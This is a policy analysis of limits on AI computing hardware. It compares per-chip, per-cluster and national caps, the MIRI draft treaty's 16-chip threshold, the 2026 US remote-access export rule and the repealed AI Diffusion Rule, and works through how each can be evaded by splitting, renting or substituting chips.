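The obvious way to avoid these rules is to split a cluster, which the draft prohibits. Governments may not break up, conceal or reassign a set of chips so that it no longer qualifies, and owners of smaller sets may not rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring. These prohibitions depend partly on intent. A university that buys 12 H100s for its physics building and 12 for its hospital across town may have no wish to avoid inspection, but its purchase records could look the same as those of a buyer who does.

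### Is 16 too low?

The number 16 follows from the draft's cap on training runs. A hidden cluster should need so long to reach the cap that the attempt is impractical or somebody notices it. The largest cluster that can go unmonitored is therefore roughly:

Number of H100s = training cap ÷ (time × speed of one H100 × fraction of peak speed reached)

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of peak, or about 10^15 operations per second for each chip. With 16 chips, a run would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and the ceiling of 10^24 in two years. Both times would double with 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster at the lower threshold from *A Narrow Path*, about 100 H100s, would reach the ceiling in less than four months, and one at the US remote-access rule's 758 H100s would reach it in about 15 days.

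Much of the disagreement about the 16-chip limit is therefore about the training cap. A treaty that allowed runs of up to 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2023 executive order required reports on models, could leave about 1,600 H100s unmonitored, and a violator would still need two years to reach that cap. A limit of 16 chips will seem absurdly strict to someone who thinks models trained with 10^25 operations are harmless, but not to someone who shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence.

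Even people who accept the cap can object that inspectors will not find such small clusters, so the cap would mainly burden people who would have obeyed anyway. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their own threshold is well below 100 chips, and they expect it to be challenging to enforce.

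Better chips will add to the burden. In 2025 it took more than two H100 servers to exceed the threshold, but one server with eight B200s already exceeds it, at about 18 H100-equivalents. If chip speed kept growing at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, within five years one or two chips would reach a limit that took 16 in 2025. The per-cluster limit would then become a per-chip limit, and small users would be hard to spare.

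A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is also arguably too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall to about five after a year and to fewer than two after two years to prevent the same models from being trained. They try to avoid this by also banning research that makes training more efficient. They mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later threshold, and the agreement's director-general could change the number immediately in an emergency, for 30 days.

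On balance, a threshold of 16 chips makes sense only alongside the treaty's other measures. Combined with the low training cap and the research ban, it gives inspectors about two years to find a hidden training run. Without the research ban, it would soon be too high. If inspectors can find clusters of 1,000 chips but not clusters of 20, the threshold in practice is closer to 1,000.

### The US remote-access rule

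The United States applied a threshold of this general kind to rented computing in November 2026. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an arrangement that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen before, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

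The rule regulates chip exports because US export controls had not covered cloud computing. The law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The Bureau now controls the chips according to how a data centre will use them, rather than declaring that renting them out is an export.

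Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips must get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 newer chips with a TPP of 36,000 each. Five of the 72-chip racks described earlier would exceed the threshold and draw about 600 kilowatts.

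The 12 million figure triggers a licence requirement rather than setting a ceiling. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials will review applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving these companies later also needs a licence, even if the original shipment was legal. Data centres that were already serving them have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

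This approach is limited because the threat of losing future deliveries may not worry a data centre that already has all the chips it wants. But operators replace their hardware every few years, so few can ignore the threat for long. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

The threshold is low enough to affect serious training. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in a month and could repeat a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about three months. But the threshold is still loose, since a customer just under it could complete four such runs a year without anyone needing a licence. It is based on the chips' combined speed, regardless of how long a customer uses them, so renting 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it while renting 700 all year doesn't.

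### Whose computing counts

A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list includes China, and the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes. The location of the office that signs the contract doesn't matter, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts but a Chinese branch of a German company doesn't. Indirect access counts too, so a data centre can't avoid the rule by selling its capacity to a reseller. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate who owns their customers.

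According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts only the computing power that these companies can use. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that sets aside 500 for a Chinese customer would therefore supply about 7.9 million TPP and stay below the threshold.

The answer is less clear if two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 each. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, but neither exceeds 12 million alone. The Bureau's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Among commentators, Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", while EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) refers to "a company". Adding customers together would suit a rule about data centres, while counting them separately would suit a rule about training large models, since two rivals are unlikely to share a training run.

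Shared hardware raises a similar difficulty. Cloud providers often assign chips from a common pool to customers hour by hour. If a Chinese customer normally uses 300 H100s in a pool of 2,000 but could use any of them, the operator might have to count either 300 chips or all 2,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing for covered customers separate. That would make the chips easy to count, but it would lose some of the efficiency that makes shared data centres attractive.

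The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shops and social media show to each user. The Bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a very large and mostly harmless use of AI chips, but it also makes the threshold depend on what the chips do. Recommender systems run on the same GPUs that companies use to train language models, and an operator can switch from one use to the other by changing only the software. A data centre that claimed the exemption for 5,000 H100s would need some way to know that its customer had not made that switch.

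The threshold does not depend on memory or bandwidth. The rule treats two data centres the same when each supplies 700 H100s' worth of speed, even if one has joined its chips in a fast network and the other rents them out as separate servers. Only the networked one could train a large model efficiently. The rule treats them the same partly because the Bureau wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and unconnected servers are good enough for running them.

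### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". Otherwise an operator could avoid it by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. Morrison Foerster describes sites as linked when a network lets them "share resources", spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. The firm's description of the definition includes no minimum bandwidth or maximum distance.

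A test based on function has an advantage over a numerical limit, because engineers can't evade it by designing a link that runs just below the limit. The MIRI draft needs its joint-work condition for the same reason. But the functions in the US definition describe ordinary cloud computing better than they describe training. Large cloud providers routinely copy data between regions to protect customers from outages, and shift work from busy sites to quiet ones. Such a provider might have to count its Chinese customers in several countries together, even if each customer's chips never exchange data with another site.

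If a developer joins two sites only to train a model, they might exchange updates to its weights without balancing any other work between them. Their owner could then argue that they do not operate as a unified whole. Officials might well reject that argument, and the phrase "share resources" gives them some basis for doing so, but an exporter has to decide whether the sites count as one cluster before shipping the chips.

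So far, lawyers have raised more questions about the aggregation test than objections to it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the Bureau might count those sites together. It also lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comments, which the Bureau accepts until January 19, 2027. EconoTimes reports only that capacity at linked sites "can be counted together". By early December the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, so nobody yet knew how strictly officials would interpret it.

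The test also depends on links between data centres, not on how much one customer rents in total. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, for a total of 7,000, or about 111 million TPP. If the providers' networks are separate, each is below the threshold. If the company connected the rented chips with its own software, the Bureau could argue that the sites had become linked. But the company wouldn't need to connect them just to run ten copies of a finished model.

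## The case for a national total

A country can obey limits on each chip and each cluster and still add hardware indefinitely, by buying more permitted chips and building more permitted clusters. Only a national total prevents this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had the same gap, because it capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not cap the number of cruisers. The signatories built a lot of them, many right up to the limit, and in 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to cap their total cruiser tonnage as well.

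A national total also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, which a per-cluster limit doesn't, since the copies can run on separate servers. With 50,000 H100s, a country could run 6,250 copies of a model that fits on one eight-chip server. A government that fears the size of a rival's AI workforce more than the rival's best model should care most about the total.

Analysts already compare countries this way. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites projections that China would make 1.8 million Huawei Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while US companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips at home. The comparison would be fairer in TPP than in number of chips. CSIS puts the Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so 1.8 million of them would equal about 510,000 to 730,000 H100s, or somewhat more if many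 were the newer 910C.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to setting national totals in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country but eased that requirement for most buyers.

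The Bureau sorted countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy as many chips as they liked for use in allied countries. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and Poland, received an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

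The allocation covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year could get no more until 2028. The Bureau planned to add up the TPP of the chips it licensed to each destination, starting in 2025 and excluding chips already there. Chips that broke or left the country would no longer count. A government that gave the United States security assurances could receive up to twice the standard allocation.

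According to CSIS, the aim was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the most advanced models, which the rule defined as those trained with 10^26 operations or more. The allocation could not guarantee this by itself, because a national total does not stop a country from using all its hardware for one training run. Fifty thousand H100s in one cluster, running at half their peak 16-bit speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 47 days.

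Many chips did not count towards the allocation. Under one exception, for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that these orders would not use up a country's cap.

The Bureau also planned to approve data-centre companies that met strict security requirements. Each approved company, called a "national validated end user", would have its own allocation in each country where the Bureau approved it. The allocation would rise from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. Several such companies could operate in the same country, each with a full allocation.

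A "universal validated end user" had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies. It could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but the Bureau limited the share of its computing power that it could place abroad:

- at most 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies,
- at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group, and
- for US companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

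These shares applied to the aggregate TPP of all advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

### One country and one company

Suppose a US cloud company with universal status owns 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. It must keep at least 1 million in the United States. It may place up to 500,000 outside the United States and the allies, but no more than 140,000 in any one country outside that group, so it needs at least four such countries to place all 500,000.

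One of these countries has the standard allocation, one national validated company, and 20 smaller buyers that each made the largest exempt purchase allowed in 2025, 2026 and 2027.

| Owner of the chips | Limit under the rule | Most H100-equivalents in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers with ordinary licences | 790,000,000 TPP for the whole country | 50,000 |
| 20 small buyers | 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer | 102,000 |
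| One national validated company | 5,064,000,000 TPP | 320,000 |
| The US cloud company | 7 percent of its own total | 140,000 |
| All owners together | None | 612,000 |

The country could hold more than 12 times its allocation without anyone breaking the rule, and a second validated company would raise that figure further. The "country cap" limited only larger purchases by companies that the United States had not vetted.

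The company's limit also rises with its worldwide total, while the country's allocation stays at 790,000,000 TPP regardless of what is installed elsewhere. Once at its 7 percent limit, the company could add 7,000 H100-equivalents in this country only if it added at least 93,000 elsewhere. If it doubled its worldwide total, it could have 280,000 in the country. CSIS thought that Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, would probably exceed the 7 percent limit there.

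### Objections and repeal

CSIS objected that the allocation would shrink as chips improved. It equated 50,000 H100s with about 22,000 of NVIDIA's B200s, 13,200 GB300s, or 6,400 of the chips it expected by 2027. This is a little misleading, because the smaller number of newer chips would have the same aggregate TPP. But a capped country would still fall further behind the United States and its allies, which had no cap. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, pointed out that one cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation with a roughly $1 billion cluster of 13,000 GB300s.

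The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the quotas covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". This objection applies to any national total, since a total counts a hospital's chips the same way as an AI laboratory's. The small-order exception spared most such buyers, but smugglers could have used it too. Patel and colleagues argue that many smugglers already buy in small quantities and could have continued with a little more paperwork. The Bureau counted orders by ultimate parent company, so a smuggler with ten shell companies would have had to hide who owned them. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei has hidden its ownership of companies this way to obtain other restricted goods.

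CSIS worried more about the political effects. It predicted that countries deliberately kept a generation behind would look for alternatives, such as designing their own mid-range chips or building on China's open models. It conceded that Huawei could not replace NVIDIA in the short term, so any harm to the United States would have come later.

The rule was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department promised a replacement "in the future". The law firm Pillsbury explains that the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime because the department had not taken the formal steps to remove it.

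The Bureau of Industry and Security took those steps in the remote-access rule of November 2026 and said it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The allocations are gone, though Morrison Foerster notes that a few other parts survive, including an exception for companies that manufacture and store chips. Because the allocations were never enforced, there is no record of whether US officials could have kept accurate totals for more than a hundred countries, or of how those countries would have reacted.

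### Three ways to count a country's hardware

A country's hardware can be counted by location, ownership or use, and US officials have tried all three. They based the Diffusion Rule's country allocations mainly on location, its company shares on ownership, and the 2026 remote-access threshold on use.

Location is the easiest to inspect, and a government has legal power over buildings in its territory. But sales records are a poor guide to where the hardware is. According to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese news report on renting computing power in South-East Asia, NVIDIA bills about 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but more than 99 percent of the equipment billed there ends up elsewhere.

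Counting by location can also be unfair to the host. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes how American and Chinese technology companies are both spending billions of dollars on data centres in Malaysia. Under a location-based total, all the chips in those data centres would count as Malaysian. Malaysia would have to turn investors away or use up its allowance on other countries' work.

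Counting chips by ownership requires deciding which country each company belongs to. The Diffusion Rule used the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, which is based in Sweden but would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. Counting by ownership also leaves out rented chips, which until November 2026 were easier for Chinese companies to get legally than chips of their own.

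The total by use comes closest to measuring how much computing a country's companies can draw on, which is what rivals worry about. It is also the hardest to measure, because it can change without any chip moving. On November 12, 2026, days before the remote-access rule came out, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad in case Washington tightened its restrictions. Each new contract would have raised China's total by use but not its other two totals.

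Regulators can measure use only if cloud companies reveal who their customers are and how much they rent. Patel and colleagues complained that the Diffusion Rule went further and made customer confidentiality "effectively illegal", because cloud companies would have had to check what clusters of more than about 10,000 GPUs were used for.

### Chinese companies' rented chips

The three totals differ most when a company from one country rents chips from a company in a second country, and the chips are in a third. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Nscale, a British company, has leasing deals worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. Under one of these deals, Tencent will have access to 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. Those chips count towards Indonesia's total by location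 and China's by use. If Nscale owns them, they count towards Britain's total by ownership.

Tencent's 6,000 GB300s provide enough computing power to matter. The conversions CSIS used imply a TPP of about 60,000 per GB300, so the 6,000 have a total TPP of about 360 million, equal to roughly 22,700 H100s. That is nearly half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Indonesia and 30 times the remote-access threshold.

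In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand. People in the industry told 华尔街见闻 that many Chinese companies train models abroad and run them at home. If so, a limit on chips inside China would restrict how many copies of a model Chinese companies could run there, but would miss much of the hardware they use for training.

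ByteDance may be the largest case. CSIS cites a forecast that it would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That is enough to run about 375,000 chips in NVIDIA's 120-kilowatt racks of 72, or 17 times as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country. But the forecast dates from early 2025, and some of the capacity may hold ordinary servers. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported in December 2026 that NVIDIA had temporarily stopped shipments to partners in the region after the new US rule.

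These reports rest partly on anonymous sources and on an allegation by a US official, so they aren't enough to establish China's total by use. But they make it very likely that this total is well above the amount of hardware Chinese companies own abroad, and that a treaty that counted only chips inside China would miss some of its most advanced hardware.

### Limits on power or on chip production

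A government could limit its data centres' electricity use rather than the TPP of their chips. A power limit would cover every running chip, including old, smuggled and domestically made ones.

At the rates of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, though, a country that kept replacing its chips could get about nine times as much computing from the same amount of power after five years. Under a fixed TPP limit, newer chips would instead let the country reach the limit with less and less electricity. If a treaty limited both power and TPP, one limit would be the tighter constraint at first, but the other might become tighter as chips improved.

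A power limit would also miss chips that are switched off, so a country could stockpile them and quickly break the limit later. It would cover web hosting and banking as well as AI, unless inspectors knew what share of a building's power went to AI chips.

Singapore shows how such a limit works, although its aim was to save electricity, not to restrict AI. In 2019 it stopped approving new data centres, after projections that they could use 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. It has since allowed only modest additions, including 80 megawatts for four data centres and a promise of another 300 megawatts. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, went from less than 400 megawatts of contracted capacity at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. This growth probably had other causes too. But a company based in Singapore can rent chips in Johor, so a national power limit restricts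 the hardware inside a country without restricting what its companies can use abroad.

A limit on chip production would act earlier, but it would affect only one of the flows that determine a country's stock:

Stock at year's end = stock at the start + production + imports − exports − chips scrapped

A production limit could cap the world's total, but to cap each country's total, governments would also have to track imports and exports. A country with no advanced factories, such as Malaysia, could comply with a production limit of zero and still import millions of chips. Taiwan's limit would count chips that end up elsewhere, because it exports nearly all the advanced chips it makes. A production limit also wouldn't cover existing chips, so whichever country had the most when it took effect would keep its lead for years. The limit would have to be set in total processing performance (TPP),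 because a cap on the number of chips or silicon wafers would reward factories for putting more performance into each one.

### Quotas for others and limits on oneself

The Diffusion Rule rationed US exports of AI hardware to other countries. It did not limit the amount in the United States, and it required the largest US cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI hardware in the country. A treaty that set national totals would bind the governments that signed it, so the United States would have to accept a limit on its own hardware.

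An exporter can enforce a quota without anyone's consent by refusing the next shipment, but only for chips it controls. The Bureau's totals would have left out any Huawei chips a country bought and all chips installed before 2025. Inspectors under a treaty would have to count both, and they would need access to chips that never crossed a border.

Governments would also have to agree on each country's total. Equal totals for the United States and China would force American companies to switch off a large share of their chips, if the projections CSIS cites are roughly right. A freeze at current levels would make the American lead permanent, so China would have little reason to sign.

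China and the United States might find it easier to agree on how to count, though not in a way that helps the treaty. China would benefit from counting by location, which leaves out the chips its companies rent in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The United States would want China's total to include those chips, but counting by use would also raise the American total, because American companies use data centres abroad. Both might settle for counting by location, which would make Malaysia responsible for the chips that Chinese and American companies use there.

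## Which substitutions each level leaves open

Even if governments agreed on how to count hardware, hardware owners could partly make up for any limit by using more of whatever it doesn't restrict. A small example with hypothetical chips and limits shows by how much. Nobody has proposed them as a set, although chip H resembles an H100 and the cluster limit resembles the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

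| | Speed | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip H | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 0.7 kW |
| Chip L | 250 TFLOP/s | 100 GB | 0.5 kW |
| Per-chip limit | 300 TFLOP/s | 100 GB | 1 kW |
| Cluster limit | 16,000 TFLOP/s | 1,280 GB | None |
| National total | 1,000,000 TFLOP/s | 80,000 GB | 1,000 kW |

(One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, here at 16 bits.)

### Each limit alone

The per-chip limit bans chip H, whose speed is more than three times the maximum. Chip L passes all three tests, so a buyer can have any number of them. Someone who wanted 1,000 H can buy 4,000 L instead and get the same 1,000,000 TFLOP/s. The slower chips draw 2,000 kilowatts instead of 700, which nearly triples the electricity bill, but they have 400,000 gigabytes of memory, five times as much as the chips they replace. Whether 4,000 slow chips can do the work of 1,000 fast ones depends on the job and on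 the links between them, but the limit doesn't stop a buyer from trying.

Under the cluster limit, the owner can use either chip. Sixteen H chips reach both the speed limit and the memory limit exactly. The speed limit alone would allow 64 L chips, but those would have 6,400 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit reduces the number to 12. Together, those 12 run at 3,000 TFLOP/s, less than a fifth of the speed of 16 H. But the owner can build any number of clusters, so they could still use 1,000 H in 63 clusters or 4,000 L in 334.

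The national total allows 1,000 H, which use up the speed and memory limits and 700 of the 1,000 kilowatts. For chip L, the speed limit would allow 4,000 and the power limit 2,000, but the memory limit allows only 800. In general, the number of identical chips that a joint limit allows is the smallest of these results, rounded down:

Chips allowed = smallest of (limit ÷ amount per chip) over all the measures

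Under a per-country limit, a country may put all its chips into one cluster. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s working together would take about 23 days to perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run. A cluster of 16 would take four years.

### The general result

The same pattern holds for any measure that adds up across chips, such as speed, memory or power. Call the amount in a single chip x. Let c be the per-chip limit, k the cluster limit and N the national total:

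- Per-chip limit: x ≤ c for every chip. With n chips, the country can have up to n × c, and n has no limit.
- Cluster limit: the sum of x in each cluster ≤ k. With m clusters, the country can have up to m × k, and m has no limit.
- National total: the sum of x over all chips ≤ N. A single cluster can contain all of N.

A per-chip limit lets a buyer use more chips, and a cluster limit lets a buyer build more clusters. A national limit caps total computing power but leaves open how it is divided among chips and clusters. Stricter limits leave the same substitutions open. If the per-chip limit in the example fell from 300 TFLOP/s to 100, a buyer would need 10,000 chips to reach 1,000,000 TFLOP/s, which would be expensive but legal.

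### Where an interconnect limit fits

The example leaves out interconnect, which has no obvious place in a national total. A drafter can still limit it per chip, per group of chips or per site.

In October 2022 the United States tried limiting the speed of each chip's links to other chips. The rule covered only chips that met several conditions at once, including, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost the same as its restricted chips but had slower links. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the government thought such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth condition and began restricting any chip that exceeded either a processing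 speed threshold or a density threshold.

The rule's main flaw was that it restricted only chips that were both fast and well connected, so a maker could escape it by reducing either speed or connectivity. A joint limit has to restrict any chip that exceeds any one threshold. If the per-chip limit in the example followed the 2022 pattern, a maker could legally sell chip H at its full 1,000 TFLOP/s after slowing its links.

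An interconnect limit works better around a group of chips than around a single chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and only about 1 megabit per second to the outside. A pod running a finished model needs to exchange only text with the outside, but pods training a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, which are far larger.

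Scher and Thiergart compared the network traffic of inference and training for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. A pod of 128 H100s processing prompts at 40,000 tokens per second needs about 85 kilobytes per second of bandwidth. In ordinary training, the same pod would have to both send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. That is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 1.5 million times the traffic needed to process prompts.

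Scher and Thiergart then assume that an evader shares updates a hundredth as often and compresses each one to a hundredth of its size. The pod would still need 13.1 megabytes per second, about 100 times what the limit allows, so training would be roughly 100 times slower. These are rough assumptions, and they call the resulting limit illustrative.

Loading the Llama model into a pod through such a slow link would take about 75 days, so operators would need a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch that switch. Pods that generate images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. An owner could hide a radio transmitter inside a pod, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks signals. A government that left the treaty could reinstall the fast cables.

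Limiting the speed of a building's internet connection is less promising. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rejects this limit because ordinary broadband is fast enough for an evader. Governments would have to slow down everyone's internet, and there are too many customers to check. The pod limit avoids this problem because it applies only inside data centres that inspectors already visit.

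The MIRI draft instead uses an interconnect speed of 25 gigabits per second to help decide which chips belong to one cluster. Owners may have faster links if they accept monitoring. The 25-gigabit figure is 25,000 times the speed that Scher and Thiergart would allow between pods, so two groups of chips could count as separate clusters under the draft and still exchange far more data than the pod limit permits.

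### The trades that remain

The table shows six ways to make up for a limit on hardware and whether each level leaves them open.

| Trade | Per-chip limit | Per-cluster limit | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips for faster chips | Open | Closed within a cluster, open across clusters | Closed |
| Memory for speed | Open unless memory has its own limit | Open unless memory has its own limit | Open unless memory has its own limit |
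| More sites for bigger sites | No need, because sites can be any size | Open unless linked sites count as one cluster | No gain, because every site counts |
| Longer runs for more hardware | Open | Open | Open |
| Renting for owning | Open if the limit applies only to some buyers | Open if customers can combine what they rent from several clusters | Open unless the total counts use |
| Chips outside the definition for chips inside it | Open | Open | Open |

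The first and third rows follow from the general result, but how well the trades work in practice does not. For example, Scher and Thiergart imagine an evader dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres, which would help the evader only if the sites could train one model together.

If a limit covers only speed, an owner can choose chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman found an example under the original MIRI threshold, which counted only speed. Fifty of NVIDIA's older A100 chips have a speed of 15.76 H100-equivalents, just below the limit of 16, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. The extra memory lets each cluster hold a larger model, which makes it easier to train a model across many small clusters.

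Rahman recommended adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, and the draft now includes one. Its effect depends on the chip:

| Chip | Most chips by speed | Most chips by memory | Speed of the largest permitted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 | 5 H100-equivalents |
| GH200 (144 GB) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Google TPU v5e (16 GB) | 80 | 80 | 16 |
| Google TPU v6e (32 GB) | 17 | 40 | 16 |

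(The speeds and memory sizes come from Rahman.)

The A100 and the GH200 reach the memory limit before the speed limit, like chip L in the example, while the TPU v6e reaches the speed limit first. According to Rahman's simulator, the memory limit reduces the largest model that fits into an unregistered cluster from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many clusters to get a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50 percent more. The extra clusters and cost would be a substantial nuisance, but a state could afford them.

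Rahman expects the memory limit to impose little burden on ordinary users. This holds for users of a server with eight H100s, but a server with eight MI325Xs exceeds the limit by itself. Manufacturers keep adding memory because customers want it for running models, so a fixed limit will affect more and more customers.

**Longer runs for more hardware.** No limit on hardware can prevent an owner from running a small cluster for a long time. What usually prevents it is that waiting doesn't pay. If chips and software are improving quickly, a developer who starts later with better ones will overtake a developer who started early. Rahman uses an existing formula for the longest run worth starting:

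Longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Rahman estimates that computing speed per dollar currently grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, the efficiency of training methods by a factor of 3, and spending on the largest models by a factor of 3.5. At these rates, the longest useful training run is about four and a half months.

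A successful treaty would slow growth in hardware, software and spending. If hardware grows by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent, the formula gives 740 days. In that time, a cluster of 16 H at half its peak speed could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, more than five times as many as in four and a half months. The slowdown would therefore make it more attractive to cheat by running a small cluster for a long time.

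The 740-day estimate depends on growth rates that Rahman chose after corresponding with the drafters, and nobody knows how fast research would continue under a ban. A longer run also gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it, which might deter a company more than a state that can keep its staff quiet.

**Renting instead of owning.** Suppose the example country has 800 L chips at home and its companies rent 500 H chips abroad. The rented chips add 500,000 TFLOP/s to the 200,000 at home. A total that counts only hardware inside the country would miss more than two thirds of the computing power its companies can use. A worldwide limit on the speed of each chip would prevent anyone from making H chips, so the companies couldn't rent them, but they could still rent unlimited numbers of L chips.

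A limit at any level has to define the chips it covers, and buyers can switch to chips outside that definition. Scher and Thiergart worry about consumer gaming GPUs, because cryptocurrency miners have already shown that people can pool large numbers of privately owned computers. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who tried this for AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues instead that pooling large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. It also points out that the US export rules already define AI chips well enough to use.

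The argument about pooling is persuasive for computers scattered across thousands of homes, whose owners would all have to take part, but less so for gaming cards that one buyer installs in a warehouse. A definition based on what hardware can do, like the one in the MIRI draft, would cover the warehouse but also some powerful desktop computers.

### The case for combining levels

Each level leaves different substitutions open, so combining limits closes several at once. This table shows the example under every combination of limits, assuming buyers want as much speed as possible and can choose only H or L.

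| Limits in force | Best legal choice | Most speed in one cluster | Most speed in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip only | Any number of L | No limit | No limit |
| Cluster only | Any number of clusters of 16 H | 16,000 TFLOP/s | No limit |
| National only | 1,000 H | 1,000,000 TFLOP/s | 1,000,000 TFLOP/s |
| Per-chip and cluster | Any number of clusters of 12 L | 3,000 TFLOP/s | No limit |
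| Per-chip and national | 800 L | 200,000 TFLOP/s | 200,000 TFLOP/s |
| Cluster and national | 1,000 H in 63 clusters | 16,000 TFLOP/s | 1,000,000 TFLOP/s |
| All three | 800 L in 67 clusters | 3,000 TFLOP/s | 200,000 TFLOP/s |

A government that wants to limit both the largest cluster and the total needs at least the cluster limit and the national total. Adding the per-chip limit cuts the speed of each cluster and of the country by about four fifths. With all three limits, the country has 66 clusters of 12 L and one of 8, which together run at 200,000 TFLOP/s.

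Combining levels also helps when one of them fails. If developers learn to train a model across all 67 clusters, the cluster limit no longer restricts the size of a training run, but the national limit still does. At half their peak speed, the 800 L chips would need about 116 days to perform 10^24 operations. Conversely, inspectors can enforce a cluster limit at known sites even if they can't be sure they have counted all the country's hardware.

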